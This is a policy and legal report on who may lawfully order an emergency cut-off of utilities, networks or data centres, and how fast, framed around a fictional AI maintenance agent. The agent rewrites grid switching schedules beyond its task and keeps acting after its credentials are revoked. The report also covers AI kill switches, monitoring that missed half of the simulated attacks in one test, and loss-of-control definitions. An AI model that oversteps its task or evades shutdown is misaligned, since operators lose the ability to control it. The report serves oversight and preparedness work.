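# Legal authority and decision speed for emergency disconnection of critical infrastructure

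## What an emergency cut-off is and where the time goes

An emergency cut-off is the deliberate disconnection of a facility, a network or a whole sector from power, communications or other systems, usually to stop harm from spreading. A sector is a group of organisations that provide one essential service, such as electricity, telecommunications or hospital care. Grid operators disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, and governments have shut down networks during unrest and war. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives both a newer reason to consider cut-offs, because utilities now use it in daily operations. If an AI system failed dangerously, someone might want the affected service cut off before the failure spread. Whether that would work depends on who can lawfully order the cut-off, how long the order takes and how much proof the person signing it needs.

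Suppose an electric utility plans its maintenance with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as giving advice. One evening the agent starts rewriting switching schedules it was not asked to change. Engineers revoke its credentials, but the changes continue. The utility constantly exchanges data with its neighbours and the regional grid operator, and state officials want the utility isolated that night.

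The case is fictional, but regulators already worry about utilities' reliance on AI. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that on 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, so the commission did not yet have one. Officials elsewhere could easily start an evening like the one in the case without knowing which AI systems the utility runs, or on whose computers.

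### Isolating the utility and stopping the AI

The officials may want to isolate the utility by closing the paths through which the failure could reach other companies. Or they may want to stop the AI itself by cutting power or network access to the computers that run it, which may be in a data centre several states away. People often confuse the two.

An order to isolate the utility must go to the utility, its neighbours, the grid operator and perhaps the telecommunications carriers. An order to stop the AI must go to the company that developed the model, the cloud company that hosts it, or whoever supplies the data centre with electricity. Either effort can succeed while the other fails. If the utility cuts its outside links, an agent hosted in the cloud can no longer control the equipment but keeps working for every other customer. If the cloud company shuts the agent down, the altered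 schedules remain in the utility's systems, and the equipment will follow them until someone corrects them.

Isolating a utility can mean disconnecting its control computers from other networks or opening the power lines that tie it to the rest of the grid. Disconnecting the computers need not interrupt anyone's power. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, led a guide to isolating vital systems, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies co-issued (WaterISAC, *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, 2026). The agencies want an operator to be able to disconnect its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, from all other networks and still deliver its service. CISA's planning horizon for running in that state is "weeks to months", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Opening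 the power lines has much heavier consequences, and an order that says only "isolate the utility" would leave the control room guessing which action the officials meant.

The guide includes a worked example for a fictional electricity transmission company. The company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own premises, then cuts all links between its business and control networks. It then drops the lower-priority links to the control systems of peer companies, and finally isolates its control systems completely. It sets the trigger for each step in advance. The agencies also warn that isolation interrupts communication between systems and forces a return to manual processes. Because this affects other utilities and the operators who schedule and dispatch power, the agencies say a company should work through the plan with them beforehand.

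The agencies wrote that guide with human intruders in mind, and its value in an AI failure depends on where the AI runs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published in December 2025, places large language models mostly in business networks and smaller predictive models closer to the machinery, with some modern controllers running a pre-trained model themselves. If the maintenance agent runs in the business network, cutting the link to the control network stops it from reaching the equipment. Cutting that link would not stop a faulty model inside a controller. Isolation would still protect the utility's neighbours, but the utility itself would have to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, as the same agencies recommend.

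### Levels of intervention

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supply a useful vocabulary for the choice of target. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, written with three colleagues, describe "intervention levels" that run from the hardware and physical infrastructure under an AI system up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. And at each level the action can be narrow or broad. For a utility and the AI it uses, the options come down to roughly these:

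| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Withdraw the model from one group of users | Withdraw it from everyone | The developer, or anyone else who hosts a copy |
| Account | Halt one request, session or agent | Suspend a company's whole account | The customer for its own agents, the provider for the customer's access |
| Facility | Disconnect one chip | Close a data centre | The data-centre or cloud company |
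| Network | Block one internet address | Sever links among many addresses | The utility at its own firewall, carriers beyond it |
| Power | Cut supply to one chip | Cut supply to a whole data centre | Site staff inside the fence, the electricity supplier outside it |

Commercial products already work at the account level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single request or an entire company account and block the credentials an agent needs to continue. The utility itself can do little more than this. The technology blogger Alex Goryachev points out that a company running agents on somebody else's model can shut down only its own integration, so tonight's officials would have to go to the provider for anything broader.

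Cutting off the AI at the power level has two problems, although it looks the simplest. Large data centres keep batteries and generators, so opening the feeder outside does not by itself stop the computers. If the data centre buys its electricity from the utility in trouble, officials would also be sending their order through the company whose switching schedules the AI is rewriting.

The difficulty of cutting off an AI depends more on how far it has spread than on the technique used. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cut-off is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and that a global one is almost impossible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes emergency shutdown as straightforward while the AI runs in a few known data centres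 and much harder once it has spread. Success therefore depends on acting before the AI spreads.

### The chain of delays

Six delays separate the start of a failure from a cut-off that officials can rely on. Someone has to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to a cause, decide what to do, issue a legal order, execute the disconnection and verify that it worked. Containment requires that

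T(detect) + T(attribute) + T(decide) + T(order) + T(execute) + T(verify) < T(cross)

where T(cross) is the time the failure needs, from its beginning, to cross the boundary that the cut-off is meant to close. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the requirement in words: an off switch helps only if people recognise the danger, locate it and interrupt it before it spreads.

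In an invented example, the bad schedules will reach a neighbouring utility six hours after the agent's first change. Engineers notice the problem after two hours and take another 90 minutes to identify the agent as the cause. Officials take two hours to decide, and their lawyers take one hour to produce an order. The utility takes 20 minutes to disconnect and 30 minutes to check its work. The total is seven hours and 20 minutes, which is too late. Instant disconnection would save only 20 minutes, so the total would still exceed six hours. A standing authority that removed the hour of legal work and halved the decision time would reduce the total to five hours and 20 minutes, within the six-hour limit.

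This report uses two measures to compare the example with past events. Order time runs from the request or triggering event to a binding order, and execution time runs from that order to the completed disconnection. If the officials' request came when the engineers blamed the agent, order time in the example would be three hours and execution time 20 minutes. Neither figure would include the three and a half hours before the request. Records of past orders also omit this earlier period, since they tend to begin with a request.

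Detection is a weak point. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Monitoring by AI developers is also patchy. In a test reported by Axios, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks through ten monitoring trials. Half were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. The attacks were designed to be hard to detect, so the results are a poor guide to how well monitoring catches ordinary faults. Even a correct alert needs a human check. According to Goryachev's account of a letter OpenAI sent to members of Congress on 2 September 2026, the people monitoring the company's agents have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is real.

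Attribution can take longer, since a hacker, a broken sensor and a faulty model may produce the same symptoms. CISA and its partners note that a model's errors are also harder to diagnose because its decisions are difficult to explain. Feldgoise and colleagues write that before issuing an order, an official has to work out where the incident comes from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check the result. An official who doesn't know where the incident comes from can only guess at the rest, or choose a measure broad enough to work whatever the source.

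Deciding to disconnect also takes time. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Vermeer argued that an owner who shuts a system down loses money and competitive position, so even a company with a working switch has reasons to wait.

Verification counts toward the total time because the first attempt may miss a link, and nobody will know the boundary is still open until someone checks. If the first attempt closes every path, the spread stops at execution and verification only confirms it. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to inspect routing tables, the lists that direct network traffic, and to test regularly whether one network can still reach the other.

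Officials who act too late to stop a failure at one boundary can fall back to a wider one. The failure takes longer to cross the wider boundary, so they have more time, but a wider cut-off does more damage and needs more senior approval. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes this escalation for deliberate responses to an AI that resists control. Authorities would first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure, with higher-level approval at each step. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence that the threat is real before the final step, and concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. The widest cut-off therefore allows the most time but is also the slowest to authorise, and it is hard to say in general whether the extra time outweighs the delay.

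His alternative for accidental failures is the circuit breaker, an automatic device that trips when a measurement passes a limit. Trading halts on stock exchanges and automatic shutdowns of nuclear reactors work this way. People make the decision and give the order when they set up the breaker, months before the emergency, so only detection, execution and verification remain once it begins. Attribution is also unnecessary, because the breaker responds to the symptom whatever the cause. But circuit breakers can trip on false alarms, and for that reason Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for widespread infrastructure shutdowns.

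### What counts as loss of control

The most serious version of the evening's events would be a loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Most AI trouble at a utility would fall outside that definition. A load-forecasting model that becomes less accurate over time could cause a blackout, but it is neither general-purpose nor autonomous. The maintenance agent is a borderline case because its engineers can no longer control it, but at nine in the evening nobody can say whether the consequences will be catastrophic.

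Other definitions would classify that evening's events differently. Gruetzemacher adopts the one in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. An official can hardly prove that before trying. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote a broader definition from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It extends to a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which the agent did with its first unrequested change. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees: "deviation", which is relatively easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. An emergency cut-off makes most sense for the bounded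 kind.

If a law made loss of control its trigger, which of these definitions it used would determine how much evidence an official needed, and therefore much of the delay. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* offers policymakers a warning framework with five severity levels, which could help with that decision but does not give anyone the authority to act.

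### Having a power, having a procedure and having used it

Legal authority to order a cut-off, a working procedure for carrying it out, and experience of doing so are separate things. CISA's isolation programme, CI Fortify, provides a procedure but no power to compel its use. It covers 16 critical infrastructure sectors and is voluntary, as ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* notes, so a utility that declined to isolate itself would only be ignoring advice. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two AI models was nearly the opposite case. The government had a power and used it, but the legal writer Alan Rozenshtein argues that it had no coherent framework for when to do so, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Where a power exists without a procedure, lawyers have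 to draft from scratch during the emergency. The time a cut-off takes can be measured only when one is actually carried out.

The evidence on cut-offs is uneven for the same reason. A statute can establish who may sign an order and what they must first find to be true, but not how long signing takes. Grid operators' rules contain deadlines that control rooms work to every day, but engineers wrote those rules for overloaded lines and failed generators. Dated records of past orders and shutdowns give actual order and execution times. Most of those events were caused by weather, war, politics or crime, where attribution was often easier than it would be with a misbehaving agent.

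AI incidents are the best guide to how fast such failures move. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites cases from 2026 to argue for mandatory standards. The companies found and disclosed those cases themselves, so the public record leaves out whatever companies missed or kept quiet. RAND runs an exercise that simulates a meeting of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises on a national response, and gives participants a scripted AI crisis. Such exercises show how people argue over a decision and what they ask for, but they don't test detection because participants are told about the crisis. Bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee when Hall wrote in September 2026, show which powers some legislators think the government lacks, but nobody can issue an order under a bill until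 it passes.

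## US emergency powers over the electric grid

Federal officials who wanted the utility isolated that night would look to two provisions of the Federal Power Act that give the Secretary of Energy emergency powers. Section 215A, which Congress added in the FAST Act of 2015, lets the Secretary order almost any measure that protects the grid, probably including disconnecting customers. But the President must first declare a grid security emergency, and an AI failure with no human attacker may not qualify. Section 202(c), which dates from 1935, does not require a presidential declaration or an attacker, but it refers to connecting facilities and supplying electricity, so the Secretary probably cannot use it to disconnect anyone.

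### The grid security emergency

The U.S. Code defines a grid security emergency as serious harm to the reliability of "critical electric infrastructure" caused by a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that disables electronics), a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by the sun), or a direct physical attack. For every cause except a physical attack, the harm must result from disruption of the devices or networks that keep the grid reliable. Imminent danger of such harm also qualifies, so the President can act before any damage occurs.

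Critical electric infrastructure means parts of the bulk-power system whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The bulk-power system is the interconnected transmission network and the power stations that keep it stable, but not the local wires that bring electricity to homes and most businesses. Congress also protected equipment that supplies designated defence sites.

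Once the President gives the Secretary a written determination that such an emergency exists, the Secretary may order any measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore reliability, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". Congress set no standard of proof for the determination. The President must promptly send the determination and a justification to the relevant congressional committees, but does not need their approval.

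Congress did not list the permitted emergency measures. In *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Stockton (2018) expects them to include load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Utilities already shed load when they run short of power, so a federal order to do it would mostly change who decides which customers to disconnect and who takes the blame. Stockton thinks government officials, and ultimately the President, should make those decisions and protect the companies from political blame.

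Under section 215A, the Secretary can issue orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of the protected infrastructure, to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, and to the regional bodies that enforce them. The section does not list AI developers or cloud companies. A large data centre that draws power directly from the transmission network might count as a "user", which Congress did not define, but Stockton reads the section as covering only power companies. The Secretary would have clearer authority to order the utility to disconnect the data centre, but the order would still have to serve the grid's reliability. If an AI in that data centre were attacking hospitals but not the grid, the Secretary would have no grounds under section 215A to cut its power.

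The Secretary's authority over local utilities is also unclear. Stockton thinks it might be reasonable to assume that the Secretary can give orders to a local distribution company that serves critical facilities, but only until the Energy Department or a court clarifies the point. If the utility in the example runs only local wires, its lawyers could dispute the order on that ground alone. The Secretary has no authority over Canadian utilities, although the US and Canadian grids are deeply interconnected.

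An order lasts at most 15 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 15 days at a time, with a new presidential determination for each renewal. A company that spends heavily on compliance can recover prudent costs through a mechanism set up by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) if it cannot reasonably recover them through its rates or market prices. If the equipment serves a designated defence site, the site's operator pays the extra cost.

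Companies that obey the order also get legal protection. If obeying makes a company break a reliability standard or another rule under the Federal Power Act, regulators cannot treat that as a violation. The company also gets the protection from environmental law that Congress attached to section 202(c). It can lose both protections if it is grossly negligent, and neither expressly covers customers' claims for blackout losses. A utility's lawyers would probably raise the risk of such claims before it cut power.

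### From the President's determination to an order

*Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how the Energy Department would use its emergency power over the grid. Most of the steps are optional when time is short.

| Step | What normally happens | Can officials skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The President gives the Secretary a written determination | No |
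| Council meeting | The department's Emergency & Incident Management Council meets at least once, creates task groups and recommends measures | Yes, if the Secretary decides another procedure suits the emergency better |
| Consultation | Officials seek the views of industry bodies, affected companies, federal and state agencies, Canada and Mexico | Yes, to the extent that urgency makes it impracticable |
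| Order | The Secretary issues the order | No |
| Communication | The department sends it to the companies concerned | No, but it may use whatever means is quickest |
| Clarification | A company may ask in writing for clarification or reconsideration | The company decides whether to ask, and the Secretary alone decides whether to suspend the order meanwhile |
| Compliance | The Secretary may demand a detailed account of what the company did, and may seek enforcement | Yes |
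| End | The order expires within 15 days unless renewed, and a company may petition to end it sooner | No |

Without the optional steps, the process requires only a written determination, an order and a message to the companies. The department intended this flexibility. In the preamble to the rule, published in the Federal Register (2018), officials wrote that the council would meet "if practicable", and they declined to adopt a commenter's proposal that an industry council vet every order first. They also confirmed that a declaration does not stop utilities from taking urgent action before an order arrives, so the engineers in the example could disconnect their own control network without waiting for one.

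No President is publicly known to have declared a grid security emergency. The public record does not entirely rule out a declaration, because the President must notify congressional committees but not the public. If there has been none, no company has received an order under this rule and no court has reviewed one.

### An AI failure with no attacker

The hardest question for the utility's case is whether a "malicious act using electronic communication" needs a malicious person. Congress did not define "malicious".

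In ordinary use, "malicious" implies an intention to do harm, which the law normally attributes to people. The rest of Congress's list supports that reading. A geomagnetic storm is the only listed cause that plainly needs no attacker, and Congress named it expressly. It could have done the same for equipment that malfunctions on its own. The Energy Department seems to have read the phrase this way too, since its 2018 preamble describes the trigger as a "cyber-attack". An earlier bill, *H.R. 5026*, which the House passed in 2010, referred to leaked grid information that someone could use "in a malicious manner". This also implies a human user, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a different clause.

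The opposing argument is that "malicious" describes the act, and Congress did not say who must commit it. The maintenance agent kept rewriting schedules after engineers revoked its credentials. A human employee who did that would look like a saboteur, and the effect on the grid would be the same. Courts cannot observe human intent directly either, so they routinely infer it from conduct. Congress also wanted the Secretary to be able to act quickly, and requiring officials to prove a human culprit first would defeat that purpose. Stockton calls the criteria for a declaration "broad and potentially ambiguous" and thinks the President should keep the flexibility this gives, though he had Russia and China in mind.

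The narrower reading looks stronger for most AI failures. A forecasting model that slowly loses accuracy involves nothing that resembles malice, and a faulty model built into a controller may not even clearly use electronic communication. The broader reading is plausible only when an agent works against the people trying to stop it. If a person directs an AI to attack the grid, the choice of reading doesn't matter, because a human attacker is using a new tool.

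Uncertainty would help the officials at first, because the President may act on imminent danger and at nine in the evening nobody has ruled out an intruder working through the agent. A determination made honestly on that basis should be defensible even if investigators later find no intruder. The President can support a second 15-day order by determining either that the emergency continues or that the measure "continues to be required". The second ground could allow the utility to stay isolated even after investigators had ruled out an intruder.

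### Section 202(c) and the power to disconnect

Under section 202(c), the Secretary can act without the President. Outside wartime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), the Secretary must first determine that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, of facilities, or of fuel or water for power stations, or "other causes". An AI that takes transmission lines out of service creates a shortage of facilities whatever its motives, so the Secretary does not have to show that it acted maliciously.

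It is less clear what the Secretary may then order. Congress authorised "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity in whatever way the department thinks will best deal with the emergency and benefit the public. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the department can temporarily require "almost any change" to the operation of the electricity system. If that is right, it should be able to order a temporary disconnection. The most promising basis for such an order is the word "delivery", because directing scarce electricity to some customers means deciding that others go without. The department has also read its powers broadly before, ordering Puerto Rico's utility in 2025 to clear vegetation around power lines, which is not among the actions Congress listed.

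But every action Congress named either supplies power or connects facilities. *The New Reliability Override* (Rolsma, 2025) traces the section to a wish to make quarrelling utilities cooperate in war or natural disaster, and the department's use of the power fits that history. The Congressional Research Service counted 39 events in which the department used it between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of them weather-related. Until 2025, every order either kept generators running or temporarily connected the main Texas grid to its neighbours. The researchers found no order that told a power station to reduce its output for lack of transmission capacity, which is a routine instruction on the grid, and they describe that use as untested. Cutting off a customer would go further still. An order that moved electricity away from a failing utility to protect its neighbours might survive a legal challenge,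 but one whose only purpose was to cut off a data centre probably would not.

The newest use of the power suggests that it is poorly suited to stopping an AI. During cold weather and heat waves in 2026, the department issued orders that let grid operators direct customers to run their backup generators. Such an order can take a customer's demand off the grid, but the customer's computers keep running on backup power.

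Section 202(c) might be more useful for reducing the harm from a disconnection that someone else carries out. If the utility's own engineers disconnected its lines from the rest of the grid, the Secretary could order power stations on either side to generate more electricity, beyond their pollution limits if necessary, so that fewer people lost power. The Secretary has issued similar orders during storms and heat waves. An order that may conflict with environmental law can last up to 90 days before it must be renewed.

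In Executive Order 14262 of 8 April 2025, President Trump told the Department of Energy to "streamline, systemize, and expedite" its section 202(c) orders for times when a grid operator forecasts that it must interrupt supply to prevent a complete grid failure. He did not say how or set a target time. He also told the department to identify power stations critical to reliability and use all available legal powers, including section 202(c), to stop them from leaving the system. Both instructions concern keeping electricity flowing, and neither makes it easier to disconnect anything. The second led to a court case about what counts as an emergency.

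### What counts as an emergency

In May 2025 the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before its long-planned retirement. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) identifies this as the department's first use of section 202(c) on its own initiative. Every earlier order had followed a formal request from a utility, a state or a regional grid operator. Michigan, two other states and a group of environmental organisations challenged the order in court.

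In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled on 11 September that the department may issue an emergency order only if a possible shortage of electricity threatens serious harm and the department itself, rather than the states, needs to act at once. A coal plant retirement that state regulators and the regional grid operator had planned for and approved did not meet that test. The government's lawyer had argued that the Secretary "is not required to wait for a blackout" and that Congress had left it to the Secretary alone to decide how much risk is too much, Inside Climate News reported. The judges wrote that the department's reading of the law "invites frequent federal interventions", as quoted in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026).

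A runaway maintenance agent is much closer to the court's idea of an emergency than an old coal plant is, because it is sudden and unplanned. Under the ruling, the Secretary's lawyers would still have to show two more things. They would have to connect the AI failure to a shortage of electricity, which is difficult if power is still flowing and the proposed remedy would cut some of it off. They would also have to explain why the state, the utility and the regional grid operator could not or would not deal with the failure. That is easier when the failure is crossing state lines than when it is confined to one company and the state commission is already directing the response.

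Despite the ruling, the department issued a seventh order for the same plant on 13 November, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*. The plant's owner puts the cost of keeping it open at more than $300 million. A coalition led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, as Law360 reported in *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The department has issued similar orders for plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, which Jones Day lists in *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). Two bills in Congress would narrow the power further. One would allow the department to delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked, and the other would limit emergencies to those that already exist or will occur within six months.

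The timing of a court ruling matters as much as its content for a cut-off. The judges set the first Campbell order aside almost 16 months after the department issued it, and the plant kept running in the meantime. An order to isolate a utility for a weekend would expire long before any comparable ruling. *FAST Act Section 61003* and the provisions enacted with it (2015) also protect companies for what they did to comply with a section 202(c) order while it was in force, even if a court later overturns the order. Doubts about the Secretary's authority are therefore more likely to delay the signing of an order, while government lawyers argue, than to stop a cut-off already under way.

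### What state officials can order

The state officials in the example have authority over the utility, but less over interstate matters. State utility commissions are the main regulators of local distribution, which section 215A may not cover. States also decide which power stations companies build, expand or shut down, as the D.C. Circuit stressed. The New York commission's demand for an inventory of utilities' AI shows that a commission can already give orders about AI, but an order to disconnect something immediately would need a basis in that state's emergency rules.

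Federal law does not rule out such an order. The section on reliability standards preserves any authority a state has to protect the safety, adequacy and reliability of electric service within its borders, provided the state's action is not inconsistent with a federal reliability standard. New York may set stricter rules, as long as they do not make service less reliable elsewhere. If someone objects to a state's action, FERC has 90 days to decide whether it conflicts with a standard. FERC can suspend the action in the meantime, but only after consulting NERC and the state.

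A state commission that ordered a utility to disconnect its control computers from outside networks would have a fairly good case that it was protecting service within the state. An order to disconnect transmission lines into a neighbouring state would interfere with interstate transmission, which the federal government regulates, and possibly with grid reliability in that state. FERC could suspend the second order, though perhaps not before the utility had carried it out.

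Governors must rely on their own states' emergency laws, which differ, because the federal provision protects existing state powers without creating new ones. Stockton notes that emergency managers and National Guard leaders in a growing number of states are preparing to work with utilities during cyber attacks. This would help a governor carry out a decision, but it does not give the governor legal power to disconnect a private company.

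### No deadline for signing

The two federal powers cap how long an order lasts, at 15 days and 90 days, but neither section limits how long the Secretary may take to issue one. Under the 2018 rule, the Secretary issues an order "as quickly as the Secretary determines that the situation requires". If the President's determination were ready and the Secretary skipped every optional step, an order could lawfully be issued within minutes, though taking three days would also comply with the rule.

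In December 2015 Congress gave the Department of Energy 180 days to adopt procedures that would let the Secretary act "expeditiously". The department published a proposal a year later, and the final rule took effect in January 2018, about 19 months late. The delay is weak evidence of how officials would behave in a crisis, but during those 19 months they would have had to respond to one without the required procedures.

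The speed of an order would depend largely on preparation. Stockton calls the onset of an attack the worst possible time to write orders and wants the department and the power companies to draft templates in advance, which the Secretary could adapt in an emergency. The companies would first need engineering studies to learn what each order would do to their systems, and Congress provided no money for them. Without those studies, a company could receive an order its equipment cannot carry out and ask the Secretary to reconsider. Stockton warns that settling such requests during an emergency could delay the most urgent actions.

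## Legal powers to shut down communications networks

Instead of disconnecting power lines, officials could cut the communications links the maintenance agent uses to reach the utility's equipment. The main federal authority for this is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President close or take over communications facilities in war or emergency. Congress wrote it for radio stations and telephone exchanges, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to the internet. Even if it does, the part that covers cables requires a state or threat of war, so it would rarely be available for an AI failure.

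### Section 706

The radio and wire clauses in govinfo's *Title 47*, the US Code's volume on communications, have different triggers. The President can use the radio clause after proclaiming an actual or threatened war, a "state of public peril or disaster", or another national emergency, or to keep the country neutral in a foreign war. The wire clause requires a proclamation of "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Under either clause, the President must also judge the measure necessary for national security or defence, but Congress set no standard of proof for that judgement.

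After a proclamation under the radio clause, the President may close any radio station, remove its equipment or hand the station to a government department, for as long as the President sees fit. The wire clause, which Congress added seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, allows the same for "any facility or station for wire communication". That power ends six months after the war or threat of war ends. Congress can end it sooner by concurrent resolution, which the President does not sign. However, a 1983 Supreme Court ruling against similar provisions makes it doubtful that such a resolution would still be binding.

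An AI failure spreading between utilities could reasonably count as a public peril or a national emergency. It would count as a threat of war only if officials suspected a foreign state. Without that suspicion, the President could probably close mobile-phone masts and microwave links but not the cables that carry most internet traffic.

Neither clause requires the President to notify Congress first or get its approval, which JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticizes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires a President who declares a national emergency to name the powers to be used and to send the proclamation to Congress, but only after issuing it. The President can leave the detailed orders to the director of the White House science office. Legally, an order under section 706 could therefore take minutes, like one under section 215A.

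A company that disobeys faces a maximum fine of only $5,000, unless it meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. An individual who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year, which would probably worry a network manager more than the company's fine. The section provides for compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but does not mention compensation when the government only closes one.

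### The dispute over the internet

The Act's definitions give the broad reading good support. The Act defines wire communication as sending signals of all kinds "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", together with the related facilities and services. This definition easily covers an internet cable.

*Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), a Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs report on the cybersecurity bill of that name, adopted the broad reading of section 706, under which the President could take over wire communications and, if the President so chose, "shut a network down". It offered little argument for this reading, citing the section itself and a Homeland Security official's testimony that the government believed it *may* have authority to direct private companies in a cyber emergency. Joseph Lieberman, the committee's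 chairman and the bill's sponsor, also hedged, saying that the President could "arguably" shut down much of the nation's communications. The broad reading helped the sponsors because it let them present their bill as a limit on an existing power.

The committee doubted that section 706 allowed narrower measures, such as ordering a carrier to block one piece of malicious code. It also doubted that the President could order a company outside the communications sector, such as an electricity generator, to protect its own networks. On that view, the President could not order a utility to disconnect itself, even though the President could shut down the network around it.

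David Opderbeck, a law professor at Seton Hall University, called the committee's conclusion "dramatic and unprecedented". He pointed out in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012) that the radio clause, read literally, would cover anything that runs on electricity. But the clause also lets the President suspend the "rules and regulations" that apply to such devices, so Opderbeck took it to cover only broadcasting equipment that the federal government already regulates. His reading does not fully answer the committee, which relied on the wire clause.

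A year later, Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013) identified another way the President's emergency powers might extend to the internet. If the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had jurisdiction over the internet to enforce network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not interfere with the traffic they carry, section 706 of the Act might apply to the internet too. Opderbeck warned supporters of neutrality that they might therefore be increasing the President's power. He wanted Congress to define the emergency powers expressly, by network layer and type of measure.

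*Building Cyber Walls* (West, 2021), by a US Army lawyer at Cyber Command, makes the fullest case against the broad reading. It concentrates on radio and largely sets aside the wire clause, because few cyber attacks amount to war. In 1934 Congress chose the word "stations" because it thought "systems" would let the President shut down whole telephone and radio systems. In 1951 the Defense Department asked to add "devices", so that the military could silence anything enemy aircraft or missiles might home in on. After an industry witness warned that the wording could cover an electric razor, Congress limited it to devices "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". West concludes that Congress excluded both personal devices and the systems that connect them, which together make up the internet.

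West's second argument was that the President no longer had any rules to suspend, because the FCC had stopped regulating internet access as a utility service in 2018. The commission reversed that decision in 2024, but a federal appeals court overturned the new rules in January 2025. West's premise therefore holds again, and for now the President cannot use the legal route that worried Opderbeck.

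West is convincing about a general internet shutdown in peacetime, but less so about the closure of particular facilities. The President's power to close a radio station applies even where there are no rules to suspend, and a mobile-phone mast is a radio station in the ordinary sense. West leaves open whether the section covers masts and satellites. In wartime, the wire clause would probably let the President close a cable or an exchange whatever traffic it carried, because the clause covers facilities rather than services. Free-speech law might still stop a broad closure. No court has ruled on any of these questions for the internet. The nearest precedent is from the First World War, when the Supreme Court upheld the President's control of the telephone lines under a separate resolution of Congress.

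West is most concerned about legal uncertainty. A President with no clear power to quarantine infected computers or part of a network might use section 706 anyway, and lawsuits could then stop the measure from working in time. The federal plan for cyber incidents relies on voluntary cooperation and gives officials no way to compel a company that refuses. West proposes a quarantine power modelled on the federal rules for infectious disease, with protections for individual rights and a clear statement of when it overrides state orders. Her definition of a cyber attack does not depend on intent, so a law using it could cover a faulty AI as well as a hacker.

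### Standard Operating Procedure 303

For mobile phones, the government does have a written procedure. Standard Operating Procedure 303, which a federal communications office approved in March 2006, describes how to shut down and restore wireless service during a crisis. The best public account of each party's role comes from NSTAC, a committee of industry executives that advises the President on telecommunications.

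A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser designates, or an official at the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides that service should stop. That person contacts the National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with the telephone companies. The center checks that the request is genuine, asks questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers in the area, which switch off the service. A similar process restores it. NSTAC's account does not make clear whether the center can refuse a genuine request if the answers are unconvincing.

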